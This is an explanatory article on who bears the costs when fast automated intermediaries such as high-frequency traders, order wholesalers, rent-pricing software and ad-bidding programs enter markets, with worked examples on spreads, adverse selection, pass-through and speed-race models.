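# Who bears the costs when fast automated intermediaries enter human markets

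## How markets work when some participants are much faster

In many markets, a computer program now stands between the buyer and the seller and reacts to news, orders and rivals' prices long before a person could. A *fast intermediary* is a program, or the firm running it, that trades, sets prices, bids or bargains between other parties at more than human speed. A *slow participant* is a person or firm that reacts at human speed, or with clearly slower technology than its counterparties. A pension fund with a modern trading desk is still slow compared with a firm that keeps its computers inside the exchange's building.

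When someone in the United States sells a share through a phone app, the broker rarely sends the order to a stock exchange. Brokers route more than 90 percent of individuals' orders for immediate trading to a few off-exchange dealers, called wholesalers, according to *Proposed Rule to Enhance Order Competition*, a 2022 fact sheet from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. The wholesaler's algorithms estimate how likely the price is to move against the wholesaler after the trade. CFA Institute's *Beyond Price Improvement* (2026) describes how that estimate affects whether the wholesaler buys the share itself, what it pays, and whether it sends the order elsewhere. The seller sees only a confirmation, almost immediately.

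The rent a letting office offers may have come from software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells such software to large landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords to set rents, and that some of its features limited rent decreases. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement that would restrict both. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved separate settlements of renters' claims over the same software.

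A small bicycle shop that wants to advertise beside Google's search results has to bid in an auction, which Google's software runs each time someone searches. The shop can let another Google product bid for it. The program's role therefore differs from case to case. The wholesaler trades for its own account, the rent software advises the landlord, and Google runs the auction and can also supply the shop's bidding software.

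### Standing offers and the price of trading at once

A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers called the order book. A standing offer, or limit order, is a commitment to buy or sell up to a certain number of shares at a stated price, and it holds until its owner cancels it. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best price on the list. The exchange's computer matches the two, giving priority to the best price and, among offers at the same price, to the earliest. This is one reason arriving slightly sooner can be worth money.

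Suppose a share's market value is $60.00. The highest standing offer to buy, the bid, is $59.99, and the lowest standing offer to sell, the ask, is $60.01. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. Someone who sells immediately receives $59.99 and so pays one cent, half the spread, to avoid waiting. That seller is a liquidity taker, and the trader whose bid they accept is a liquidity provider. The seller could instead become a liquidity provider by posting an offer at $60.01 and waiting. They would receive two cents more if a buyer accepted, but the share price might fall first.

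Until the early 1990s, human dealers and floor specialists did most of the quoting, and each large US company's shares traded mainly in one place. *The New Stock Market* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2015) describes the system that replaced this one, with almost sixty competing trading venues on which high-frequency traders post most of the limit orders that end in a trade. These traders are firms whose computers constantly revise their offers as orders and prices change across the market.

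Buying at $59.99 and selling at $60.01 looks like easy money for the liquidity provider. The difficulty is adverse selection, the loss a provider makes by trading with someone who knows more or reacts sooner. Fox and colleagues work through a case. An announcement is about to move the $60 share to $61 or to $59, with equal probability. One order in a hundred comes from a trader who already knows which; the rest come from people who buy or sell for other reasons. If the provider's ask is A, it breaks even on sales when

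0.005 × (A − 61) + 0.495 × (A − 60) = 0.

The 0.005 is the chance that an order comes from an informed trader with good news, and the 0.495 is the chance that it comes from an uninformed buyer. Solving for the ask gives A = $60.01, and the same reasoning gives a bid of $59.99. The whole two-cent spread in this example exists because one order in a hundred comes from an informed trader.

Over a thousand trades of one share each, 990 uninformed traders pay one cent apiece, or $9.90 in total. Ten informed traders gain 99 cents apiece, also $9.90. The liquidity provider keeps nothing and passes the uninformed traders' money to the informed ones. If 5% of orders came from informed traders, the spread would have to be ten cents for the provider to break even.

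Fox and colleagues count traders as "informed" if they act on a public announcement before liquidity providers can change their offers, even if they have no secret knowledge. An offer that no longer reflects public news is a stale quote. Latency is the delay between an event and a participant's reaction reaching the market. Latency arbitrage is trading against stale quotes before their owners can cancel them.

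### Posted prices and advertising auctions

Most shops and landlords post a price, and the buyer accepts it or leaves. Pricing software calculates a price from data such as past sales, vacancies and rivals' prices, and the price either goes to a manager for review or straight to the customer. The calculation may be a fixed rule, such as "stay one percent below the nearest competitor", or a statistical model of how many buyers each price would drive away. The quantity to watch is the markup, the amount by which the price exceeds the seller's cost of one more unit, rather than the spread. Aldridge (2026) points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that posted prices also prevent some worthwhile trades, because a buyer who would pay more than the seller's cost but less than the posted price goes away.

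In an advertising auction, a shop states the most it will pay for a click, and it often pays less. Google says it runs a separate auction for each advertising position on the page. Its software ranks the competing advertisements by the bid, the quality of the advertisement and the web page it links to, the expected effect of extras such as a phone number, and the context of the search, including the searcher's location and device. A relevant advertisement can therefore beat one with a higher bid. Advertisements must also meet minimum quality thresholds. No shopkeeper could choose a bid for every search, so many leave the bidding to software and set only a goal, such as getting as many purchases as possible. Google's *Smart Bidding* computes a new bid for each auction from signals that include the device, the browser and the time of day.

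### Four advantages that pass for speed

Aldridge's survey treats speed, information and control over the order of transactions as separate problems of market design. Computational skill should be added to the list. A firm may have any of these advantages without the others, but complaints about fast intermediaries tend to blame speed for every problem.

Traders with lower latency can react sooner. High-frequency traders pay to place their computers next to the exchange's own (co-location) and link their machines at different exchanges with specialised fibre-optic cable. This lets them see price changes slightly before the public US feed of best prices shows them. Suppose such a firm has the best ask on one exchange, $60.01, when a pension fund offers shares at $60.00 on another. Until the public feed updates, a buyer's order may still go to the first exchange and pay $60.01. The fast firm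 sells there, buys from the pension fund at $60.00, and keeps a cent per share without risk. A US regulation, Rule 611, requires venues to guard against trades at prices worse than the best public quote elsewhere, but it does not protect a quote that has not yet reached the feed. The SEC proposed rescinding the rule in June 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*.

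Knowing more than other participants differs from being faster, because the advantage may last for days or months. Company insiders have this advantage, and so do landlords whose software draws on rivals' unpublished leases. Delaying everyone's orders by a second would barely reduce it.

One firm can also draw better conclusions than another from facts that both receive at the same moment. Google's *About Smart Bidding* advertises this kind of advantage, describing algorithms that use more parameters than a person or team could compute. The wholesaler can gain the same kind of advantage by sorting customers' orders, and a hedge fund can gain it by analyzing published accounts.

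The remaining advantage is control over who may trade with an order, or over the sequence in which orders execute. Wholesalers pay many brokers to send them customers' orders, a practice called payment for order flow. It involved 27 percent of US share-trading volume in 2025, according to a rating agency's analysis reported by Investment Executive. Individuals' orders are attractive because they carry little adverse selection, and wholesalers return part of that benefit as slightly better prices. The SEC estimated in 2022 that wholesalers kept about one cent per hundred dollars traded, or $1.5 billion a year, that customers would have received under more competition. It proposed requiring these orders to go to auction before wholesalers could fill them, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

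Control over the sequence of trades is easiest to see on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Every twelve seconds, a specialist called a block builder chooses which waiting transactions to include and in what sequence. Whoever controls the sequence can buy just before a customer's buy order, let that order push the price up, and sell just after it.

The remedies that can work depend on these distinctions. A batch auction collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at one price, so a trader gains nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier within the interval. Ethereum also processes transactions in batches, but the trades inside a batch execute one after another at changing prices. Aldridge observes that the profit from going first passed from the fastest trader to the builder.

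In practice, a fast trader can combine these advantages. When a large investor splits a purchase among several exchanges, a fast trader may see the part that arrives first, infer that more is coming, and raise its asking prices on the other exchanges before the rest arrives. The trader has to both see the first part early and infer correctly from it, but critics who call the practice "electronic front running" usually mention only the early view.

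### What happens when fast intermediaries enter

Fast trading programs can both help and hurt slower participants, according to *What do we know about high frequency trading*, a 2013 review by the economist Charles Jones. The programs can do the dealer's work for less, and competition among them can pass the saving on through narrower spreads and smaller commissions. But their speed can also put everyone else at a disadvantage, which worsens adverse selection. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* describes a similar divide in the political debate, where supporters credit high-frequency trading with cheaper trades and critics object to a two-tier market in which some firms buy quicker access.

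Replacing a human dealer with faster programs can lower or raise what an uninformed buyer pays, as an example with invented costs shows. In the earlier example of the $60 share, suppose the dealer's wages and office add two cents a share. With one informed order in a hundred, the dealer must ask $60.03, so an uninformed buyer pays three cents above the share's value. If programs that cost a fifth of a cent per share replace the dealer and nothing else changes, the buyer pays 1.2 cents above value. But if other fast firms now trade against stale quotes, and the proportion of informed orders rises to five in a hundred, the buyer pays 5.2 cents, more than with the dealer. The buyer would pay the same three cents as before if the proportion rose to 2.8 in a hundred.

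A fast liquidity provider can also withdraw its own quotes sooner, which keeps that number down. The outcome therefore depends on whether the traders who gain speed mainly post offers or accept them, and many firms do both. As the spread widens, some uninformed traders give up, the remaining orders are more likely to be informed, and the spread has to widen again, so it may not settle at a somewhat higher level. Fox and colleagues note that trade can break down altogether.

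The same opposition appears in markets without an order book. AI agents are programs, built on language models, that search, negotiate or buy for a user with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that they may search more easily than people or know more about the products on offer, and either could make sellers compete harder. But if a seller's program matches every price cut before customers can switch, its rivals have little reason to cut prices. The fast reaction then hurts buyers, even though nobody has traded on a stale quote.

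### Transfers and real resource costs

The $9.90 that passed from uninformed to informed traders is a transfer, which moves money from one participant to another without changing the total. If software raises a tenant's rent by $50 a month and the tenant stays, the extra rent is also a transfer, from tenant to landlord. A real resource cost leaves the participants worse off as a group, because it uses up labour or equipment or prevents a worthwhile trade.

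Transfers still matter, because the tenant is $50 poorer whatever happens to the total. Fox and colleagues track transfers partly because they count a sense of fairness among the goals of a stock market, and partly because people change their behaviour when they expect to lose.

One such change is that firms spend money competing on speed. A trading firm will buy a faster connection if it expects to gain more than the connection costs, and its rivals must then buy one too or lose out. Aldridge compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm invests although all would keep more if none did. The gains that fund this spending are transferred from other market participants, but the cables and engineers use up real resources.

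Spending to gain an advantage over other traders can make share prices more accurate, which helps direct capital to promising companies. When informed traders buy ahead of good news, liquidity providers raise their quotes, and the price moves toward $61 before the announcement. This benefit is a fair defence of research into what a company is worth, but a much weaker defence of reaching the exchange a few microseconds before another firm that has read the same announcement, since hardly any investment decision could depend on the price adjusting that much sooner.

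The other change in behaviour is exit, which means trading less or leaving the market. Suppose the person with the phone app needs cash and would sell the share for anything above $59.96. At a bid of $59.99, the sale goes ahead. If the spread widens to ten cents, the bid falls to $59.95 and the person keeps the share. The market valued it at $60.00, so four cents of possible gain are lost and nobody receives them. In Aldridge's comparison of trading venues, worse prices for uninformed traders count only as a transfer, while the real loss comes from traders who expect poor prices and stay away. Records of completed trades don't show this loss, just as records of signed leases don't show a flat left empty because its rent is too high.

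## How to measure who gains and who pays

A bid-ask spread that narrows after fast firms arrive benefits someone, but slow participants may not be better off. To find out, an analyst first has to decide who belongs to each group and estimate what would have happened if the fast firms had stayed out. The analyst can then compare the prices people paid, and add what slow traders lost on their own standing offers and the value of the trades that no longer happen. The total may still not show who pays in the end, because brokers, funds and shops can pass a gain or a loss on to their customers.

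In a hypothetical market, a taker pays half the bid-ask spread to trade at once. That cost is 2 cents a share before fast firms enter and 1 cent afterwards. Slow traders who still post standing offers earn less on each trade and lose more to traders who react to news first. Others who used to post offers have stopped trading.

| Slow participants | Shares | Change per share | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
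| Takers | 1,000 | +1 cent | +$10 |
| Providers | 400 | −2 cents | −$8 |
| People who left | 100 | −3 cents | −$3 |
| All slow participants | | | −$1 |

Slow participants as a whole lose $1 even though the spread has halved. Measuring only the spread would give a gain of $10, and using complete trading records would give a gain of $2. The gain becomes a loss only when we count the 100 shares that nobody traded, at 3 cents each. That 3-cent value is the hardest number in the ledger to observe. If it were 1 cent, the group would gain $1.

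The result also depends on the assumption that the half-spread would have stayed at 2 cents without the fast firms. If competition among human dealers would have reduced it to 1.5 cents anyway, the fast firms caused only $5 of the takers' saving, and the group's loss grows to $6.

### What one trade costs

The spread on display is not always what people pay, since some orders get a better price and large ones often get a worse one. The effective half-spread compares the actual price with the midpoint, which lies halfway between the best bid and the best ask. Write P for the price, M for the midpoint when the order arrives, M₅ for the midpoint five minutes after the trade, and d for the direction: +1 if the taker buys, −1 if the taker sells. Then

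effective half-spread = d × (P − M)

realized half-spread = d × (P − M₅)

price impact = d × (M₅ − M)

and the effective half-spread equals the realized half-spread plus the price impact.

In an example from Hasbrouck (2018), *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)*, a buyer pays $10.40 for a share when the midpoint is $10.35, so the buyer pays 5 cents above the midpoint. Five minutes later the midpoint is $10.37. The liquidity provider has sold for $10.40 a share now valued at $10.37, a gain of 3 cents. The other 2 cents are price impact, the amount by which the midpoint moved against the provider. In another example, the buyer pays only 1 cent above the midpoint, but the midpoint then rises by 5 cents and the provider loses 4 cents.

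The slow providers in the ledger could lose their 2 cents a share in this way. For example, they might once have collected a half-spread of 2 cents and lost 1 cent to price impact, keeping 1 cent a share. If they now collect 1 cent and lose 2 cents to price impact, they lose 1 cent a share overall, which leaves them 2 cents a share worse off than before.

The realized half-spread differs from the provider's profit because it leaves out wages, equipment and exchange fees. It also values the share at a moment the analyst picks, when a fast provider may have resold it within a second. The five-minute interval comes from Rule 605, which requires US trading venues to publish monthly statistics on how well they execute orders. The SEC's *Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2024) amended the rule to require several intervals, which Law360 lists as 50 milliseconds, one second, 15 seconds,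 one minute and five minutes. The compliance date for the new reports was August 1, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026), and brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts must publish them too. The reports give effective and realized spreads, which are twice the half-spreads defined here and so can be compared with the full quoted spread.

The midpoint is only an estimate of what a share is worth. Hagströmer (2017), in *Bias in the Effective Bid-Ask Spread*, gives the example of a share worth $25.0025, with a bid of $25.00 and an ask of $25.01. Selling at once costs a quarter of a cent and buying costs three-quarters, but measured from the midpoint both cost half a cent. Traders who can estimate the true value will tend to trade when the true cost is lower than the midpoint suggests. In one week of Nasdaq trading in 2010, high-frequency takers appeared to pay an effective spread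 of 2.22 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when measured from the midpoint. By Hagströmer's better estimate of value, they paid 1.13. The midpoint measure overstated their costs by 97 percent and other traders' costs by 39 percent, so it hid part of the high-frequency takers' cost advantage.

Mistakes about the direction d can also distort the result. Many public trade records omit it, so researchers infer it, usually by counting a trade above the midpoint as a purchase and one below as a sale. Dubach (2026), in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, checked this rule on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens. Dubach recovered the taker's true side from the public blockchain on which Polymarket settles trades. The rule got about 94 percent of directions right but overstated the average effective spread by 0.429 cents a share over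 16.4 million trades. The errors raise the estimate because a taker who sells above the recorded midpoint has a negative cost, and the rule mistakes the sale for a purchase and makes the cost positive.

### Large orders, missed orders and trading profit

The official effective spread uses the midpoint at the moment the broker or exchange receives the order, so it leaves out whatever a slow participant lost between deciding to trade and getting the order there. Implementation shortfall is the difference between the profit an investor would have made on paper, trading the whole amount at a benchmark price, and the profit the investor actually made. It can include the loss from delay if the analyst uses the price at the time of the decision as the benchmark.

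The two measures can differ a lot for a large order. In Hasbrouck's example, a fund wants 10,000 shares when the midpoint is $20.035 and the best ask is $20.05. It buys 3,000 shares at $20.05, 2,000 at $20.06 and 5,000 at $20.08. The average price is $20.067, which is 3.2 cents a share above the midpoint, for a total shortfall of $320. An estimate based on half the quoted spread, 1.5 cents a share, would have been $150.

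Orders that never execute are harder to account for. Suppose the spread is 10 cents and a fund sends 100 market orders to buy and 100 limit orders at the bid. The market orders cost 5 cents a share, and the limit orders that execute cost minus 5 cents, since the fund buys below the midpoint. Counting only executed orders makes limit orders look too cheap, because they tend to execute when the price is falling and fail when it rises. One remedy is to assume that the fund buys the missing shares at the day's closing price. If the midpoint was $50.10 when the fund placed its order and the share closes at $52.00, the missed order has a shortfall of $1.90 a share.

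This corrects the record only for orders that someone sent. People who left the market the ledger covers sent none, so the analyst needs to estimate what trading would have been worth to them.

Each group's trading profit also measures these transfers. For a group that starts with no shares, it is the cash from sales, minus the cash spent on purchases, plus the market value of the shares left at the end. Suppose slow takers buy 100 shares at $60.01, sell 60 at $59.99 and hold the other 40, which are worth $60.00 each. They have paid $6,001.00 and have $3,599.40 in cash from sales and $2,400.00 in shares, so they have lost $1.60, or one cent on each of the 160 shares traded. Before fees, all groups' profits add up to zero, so whatever one group loses, the others gain. The final valuation can be disputed for shares, but not for a settled prediction-market contract, which is worth a dollar or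 nothing.

Trading can be sensible even when the trading profit is negative. A person who sells shares to pay the rent may lose a cent on the trade and still be much better off for having sold.

### From the trader to the final payer

Incidence is the final division of a gain or a cost, after every price has adjusted. It depends on pass-through, the share of a cost change that reaches the next party in the chain. For example, the takers who save $10 in the ledger may be trading for other people. If a broker handles the orders and passes on only 60 percent of the saving, its customers receive $6, and the loss to the slow people behind the orders grows from $1 to $5.

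The basic rules economists worked out for who bears a tax also apply to a fee that an intermediary collects on each sale. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, set them out for markets with different degrees of competition. In every case, the buyer and seller split the cost the same way regardless of which of them pays the fee. If a platform charges the seller a dollar, the seller raises the price by some amount. If it charges the buyer instead, the listed price falls until both sides are exactly where they would have been if the seller had been charged.

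With many competing sellers, the pass-through rate of a small fee is

ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS)

where εD and εS are the elasticities of demand and supply, the percentages by which buyers and sellers change their quantities when the price changes by one percent. If sellers respond three times as strongly as buyers, ρ is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. Buyers then bear 75 cents of each dollar and sellers 25. The side that finds it harder to walk away pays more.

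Suppose a seller has no competitors, its customers buy a − p units at price p, and each unit costs c to produce. Profit is highest at a price of (a + c)/2, so if software cuts the cost by 10 cents, the price falls by 5 cents and the seller keeps the rest. The seller would also pass on half of a new fee. But Weyl and Fabinger show that its profits still fall by the whole fee, because it had already chosen the most profitable price and gains nothing by adjusting it slightly. For each dollar that a small fee raises, the seller loses a dollar and its customers lose 50 cents. An intermediary that keeps a share of each payment can therefore cost the two sides more than it collects.

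### What an average can hide

Average trading costs can fall while each group of traders pays the same or more per share. Suppose slow traders trade 500 shares at a cost of 2 cents per share and fast traders trade 500 at 1 cent, for an average of 1.5 cents. If the slow traders' cost then rises to 2.5 cents, most of them may stop trading. If slow traders now trade only 100 shares and fast traders trade 900, still at 1 cent, the average falls to 1.15 cents.

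The remedy is to report each group separately, but the groups in public statistics only roughly match the people we want to measure. The smallest size class in the old Rule 605 reports began at 100 shares, so at $60 a share, an order for less than $6,000 did not appear. The current rule, set out in eCFR's *NMS security designation and definitions*, has ten order types and 24 size classes, starting with orders under $250 for less than one share. Separating the order types matters because the same change can help a person who accepts offers and hurt one who posts them, as it does in the ledger. None of the classes records the customer's wealth, though, so a pension fund that splits a large purchase into small pieces can end up in the same class as a student buying two shares.

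Skill is even harder to separate from speed. Hagströmer's fast traders paid less partly because they estimated the share's value better and timed their trades well, and a slower trader with the same estimate might have made some of the same gain.

### Finding the fast traders

Public US data do not name the parties to a trade. Researchers have instead used substitutes, such as the volume of quotes per share traded, but these also pick up slower algorithms. They also don't distinguish programs that post offers from programs that accept them, and the outcome for slow participants depends largely on the balance between the two.

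In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) used a rare data set in which Nasdaq had marked whether a high-frequency firm was on either side of each trade in 120 stocks in 2009. They trained a model to predict what share of a stock's volume involves fast firms as liquidity providers, and separately as takers, from 24 daily figures that anyone can compute from public data. The model averages many randomized decision trees, each of which sorts trading days by simple thresholds. It predicts more activity by fast providers when the order book is deep, and more by fast takers when traders make heavy use of orders that sweep several exchanges at once. The researchers then applied the model to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023.

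A model trained on 2009 data could easily be measuring something else by 2017, so its estimates were checked against events that should change fast trading in a known direction. In July 2017, the exchange NYSE Amex imposed a 700-microsecond round-trip delay. The estimated share of fast takers in its stocks fell by 2.8 percent relative to its earlier average, and that of fast providers fell by 4.6 percent. When Nasdaq cut the delay in one of its data feeds in 2011, the two shares rose by 0.7 and 1.1 percent.

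They also obtained labelled trades from Euronext Paris, where the French regulator classifies firms mainly by how many orders they cancel and how quickly. A model trained there on 2009 data still predicted fast trading in 2017. They report that the Paris model explained 72 percent of the total variation in fast trading. But after they removed each stock's usual level and each day's market-wide level, the predictions explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation. In Paris, at least, the method seems much better at telling which stocks attract fast firms than at tracking one stock from day to day. It also estimates fast trading's share of volume without identifying any trader, so it cannot be used to measure trading profits by group.

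### From a loss to its cause

Even a perfect record of a group's losses would not prove that speed caused them. Slow traders may also know less or choose worse moments to trade, and might lose as much to a slow human with better judgement. Fund managers complain that prices rise before their large orders are filled because other traders detect the orders and buy first. Hasbrouck suggests a more ordinary possibility, that other funds are watching the same indicators and also deciding to buy.

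Accounting can show where the money went. If exchange messages are precise enough to show who arrived microseconds too late, it can also isolate the trades in which speed decided the winner. But it can't show what would have happened in a market without races, because the loser of a race might have posted a different price there or not traded at all.

A natural experiment can be used to estimate the effect of one particular change. When Nasdaq upgraded its feed in October 2011, stocks with tickers beginning with A or B got the faster version on the 10th and the others got it a week later. The first letter of a ticker has no obvious bearing on trading costs, so any difference in costs that emerged between the two groups that week probably came from the feed. But the upgrade made the feed two milliseconds faster in a market already full of fast firms, so its effect is little evidence of what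 would happen if those firms left. The comparison also misleads if firms move their trading from one set of stocks to the other.

Where no such event is available, researchers may use an instrument, a variable that shifts fast trading and is assumed to affect the outcome only through that trading. Ibikunle and colleagues used a stock's past price. The minimum price step of one cent is a tiny fraction of an expensive share's price, so its quotes go stale after smaller changes in value, which attracts fast takers. For a cheap share, the cent is a larger fraction, and a place near the front of the queue is worth more to fast providers. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in fast liquidity provision is associated with 28 percent lower spreads, and the same increase in fast liquidity taking with 38 percent higher spreads.

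Both estimates rest on the same link between share price and spreads. With share price as the only instrument, the method divides that link by the link between share price and each kind of fast trading. Since a higher share price goes with more fast taking and less fast provision, the two estimates were bound to have opposite signs. The researchers also report a separate method that estimates both effects together and finds the same signs. They warn against reading the magnitudes as sharp causal effects, because a share's price could affect its spread in other ways. The pattern fits the theory well, but its percentages should not be used directly to calculate who gains and who pays.

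A structural model uses assumptions to go beyond the observed data. The researcher specifies what buyers and sellers want and how they compete, estimates their values and costs from observed behaviour, and computes the outcome under rules that no market has tried. Researchers can use such a model to estimate the monetary loss when participants leave a market, or to test whether landlords who share software set rents as competitors would. If the model assumes the wrong kind of competition, its counterfactual predictions will be wrong, however well it fits the existing data.

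In a laboratory experiment, the researcher tells each buyer what a purchase is worth and so knows the value of every missed trade, including the 3 cents that had to be assumed in the ledger. Randomly assigning people to a fast or a slow market also keeps differences in skill from biasing the comparison. But a few dozen people trading for an hour cannot reproduce years of investment in faster equipment or the gradual departure of customers.

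### A research design for prediction markets

In prediction markets, researchers can plan the measurement while professional firms are still moving in. Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, runs a market-maker program and pays incentives for liquidity. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) sets out how to study who benefits. The design separates official market makers, subsidies for standing offers, and easier access for automated traders, because each may have a different effect. A growing share of professional traders would result from these changes, so Dalen would measure it as an intermediate step rather than another cause.

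If an exchange introduces a program in some markets before others, a researcher can compare each market that joins with markets that have not yet joined. The older method of pooling all markets and dates in one regression also compares late joiners with early ones, which distorts the result if the effect on the early joiners is still growing. Dalen would also run the analysis with false starting dates, which should show no effect.

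Dalen then asks how much of the improvement on display reaches each group of traders, sorted by order size or by some sign of their speed:

pass-through to a group = fall in the group's effective spread / fall in the quoted spread

A group's pass-through is the change in its effective spread divided by the change in the quoted spread. If the quoted spread narrows by 1 cent and slow takers' effective spread narrows by 0.4 cents, their pass-through is 0.4. (For taxes, pass-through measures how much of a cost sellers pass on to buyers.) The "shock wedge" is a group's pass-through just after news minus its pass-through in calm periods. If slow takers' pass-through drops from 0.4 to −0.2 when news arrives, the wedge is −0.6. A monthly inflation report is a good test because everyone knows when it will come out, but some traders can react much sooner than others.

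Dalen tried the calculations on simulated markets. With more institutional liquidity, costs for small, slow takers fell from 6.9 to 6.6 on Dalen's index in calm periods but rose from 11.2 to 11.5 during shocks. Large hedged traders gained in both conditions. Dalen designed the simulation to produce patterns of this kind, so the results can be used to check the method but not as evidence about Kalshi or Polymarket.

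With real data, the starting dates are likely to be the weak point, because an exchange will probably recruit market makers for contracts it expects to be popular, and popularity narrows spreads by itself. A test with false starting dates can detect this problem only if the extra trading begins before the program does.

The other difficulty is that some traders leave the market. Dalen would first report the changes in quoted and effective spreads, pass-through and the shock wedge, all of which describe trades that took place. If the slow traders who lose most are the first to leave, pass-through to those who remain will look better than it was for the original group. Polymarket's blockchain lets researchers follow the same accounts over time and see who stopped trading, but it doesn't show what the missing trades would have been worth to them.

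## Speed races in theory and in exchange message data

A liquidity provider can lose money on public news even if no one else in the market is faster. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute this loss to exchanges accepting orders at any instant and processing them one at a time. When news makes a quote stale, the provider sends a message to cancel it, and other firms send orders to trade against it. All the messages may leave within the same millionth of a second, but the exchange has to process one first. If the provider has four equally fast rivals, its cancellation is processed first only one time in five.

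Their model centers on a market for one share, whose value everyone can see. Investors arrive at rate *a*, and each must buy or sell one share at once, paying the half-spread *h*. News arrives at rate *b* and moves the value up or down by *J*, which is more than *h*. One of *N* equally fast firms posts quotes, and the others wait to "snipe" them, which means trading against them when they are stale. After good news, a successful sniper pays *h* above the old value for a share that has risen by *J*, so it gains *J* − *h* at the expense of the firm that posted the quote.

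The provider wins one race in *N* and loses the rest, so its profit is

a × h − b × (N − 1)/N × (J − h)

and each sniper's profit is

b × (1/N) × (J − h).

Firms can switch between the two roles. If quoting paid better, a sniper would offer a slightly narrower spread and take over the investors' business, so competition moves the half-spread until both roles pay the same. Setting the two profits equal, *N* drops out:

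a × h = b × (J − h).

Suppose ten investors arrive each minute, and news arrives once a minute and moves the value by 11 cents. The half-spread h then satisfies 10h = 11 − h, so h is 1 cent and investors pay 10 cents a minute in total. With five firms, each of the four snipers makes 2 cents a minute. The provider collects 10 cents from investors and loses 8 to the snipers, so it keeps 2. Together the five firms receive the 10 cents that investors pay, even though nobody in this market has private information.

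A slow provider, which loses every race, would collect 10 cents a minute and lose the same amount. It would break even at the same half-spread, so slow firms can keep posting offers alongside fast ones.

### Why faster equipment does not shrink the prize

Firms compete for the investors' 10 cents a minute by spending on speed. If staying in the race costs each firm 2 cents a minute, five firms can afford it, and they spend the whole 10 cents on cables, computers and engineers, which turns a transfer from investors into a real resource cost. If the cost falls to 1 cent, ten firms can afford it, and together they still spend 10 cents.

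The equation for the half-spread contains no term for latency. If every firm cuts its reaction time from a millisecond to a microsecond, a stale quote lasts a thousandth as long, but somebody still reaches it first and gains the same 10 cents. Only the number of investors and the frequency and size of news affect the prize. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago that saved about three milliseconds. In the model, the first firm to use such a cable wins every race until its rivals use it too.

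This result depends on snipers and providers gaining speed together. If only providers became faster, the half-spread would fall towards zero. The model also assumes that investors trade regardless of the spread, so it does not account for investors leaving the market.

### The theoretical case for batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. This would make a small lead in speed almost worthless. Suppose one firm is 100 microseconds faster than the provider. In a continuous market, the faster firm wins every race between them. With an auction every 100,000 microseconds, its lead matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before the auction, which happens one time in a thousand. Otherwise, the provider has time to cancel its quote before the auction.

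Even when the provider is too late to cancel a stale offer, snipers in the auction have to compete on price. Suppose the share's value has just risen by 11 cents and four firms want to buy at a stale offer 1 cent above the old value. In a continuous market, the first order to arrive gets the share at that price. In the auction, a firm that bids 5 cents above the old value loses to one that bids 6, and this competition pushes the price close to 11 cents above the old value. The provider then sells the share for about what it is worth and has no sniping losses to recover, so the half-spread in the example falls to zero.

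An auction does not protect the provider from a trader who is the only one to know the news, because nobody bids against that trader. The provider still needs a spread to cover losses to such traders.

Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued, in a letter to the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, that continuous trading implicitly treats computers as infinitely fast, whereas batching allows for their limits. If a million messages about one share arrived at once, a continuous exchange would have to process them one by one while prices elsewhere kept moving. They also expected batching to increase the number of shares on offer near the best price, which should make sudden crashes less likely.

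*Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, by Budish, Lee and Shim, mentions an asymmetric speed bump as another possible remedy. The exchange briefly delays orders that accept standing offers but not cancellations, which gives providers the head start they lack in the basic model. How people trade under such rules has to be studied empirically, for example in laboratory markets and through Taiwan's switch in the opposite direction, from batch auctions to continuous trading.

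### When speed also helps traders find each other

Speed produces nothing useful in the arms-race model, so all the money firms spend on it is wasted. *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2011) gives speed a benefit as well. In its model, institutions value the same share differently, perhaps because of tax or regulation, so they can gain by trading with one another. An institution that pays a fixed cost to become fast is more likely to find an attractive offer among the many trading venues. It also learns before the slow institutions whether the share's value has gone up or down.

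An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects work against each other. Suppose a share is worth 4 cents more to a pension fund than its market value. While the fund is slow, it finds an offer half the time and pays 1 cent above market value, for an average gain of 1.5 cents. If it became fast and found an offer every time at the same price, it would gain 3 cents. The extra 1.5 cents comes from trades that would not otherwise have happened, so it is a gain for the market as a whole. But as more institutions become fast and trade on early news, everyone else faces more adverse selection. If a slow fund then has to pay 3 cents above market value, its average gain falls to half a cent, and if the price rises more than 4 cents above market value, it stops trading.

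An institution deciding whether to become fast considers its own gain and ignores the losses it causes others. It will pay 1 cent for equipment that earns it 1.5 cents, even if the equipment makes others lose a cent and leaves the group half a cent worse off. The model therefore predicts too much investment in speed. If slow institutions' profits fall faster than fast ones' as more institutions speed up, each one that switches also gives the rest a stronger reason to follow. The same market could then settle with few fast institutions or with many, depending on what each expects the others to do.

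In this 2011 draft, large institutions become fast because they can spread the fixed cost over more kinds of assets. Small institutions stay slow, bear most of the adverse selection, and leave the market when fast trading becomes common. The arms-race model's assumptions exclude the loss from their exit.

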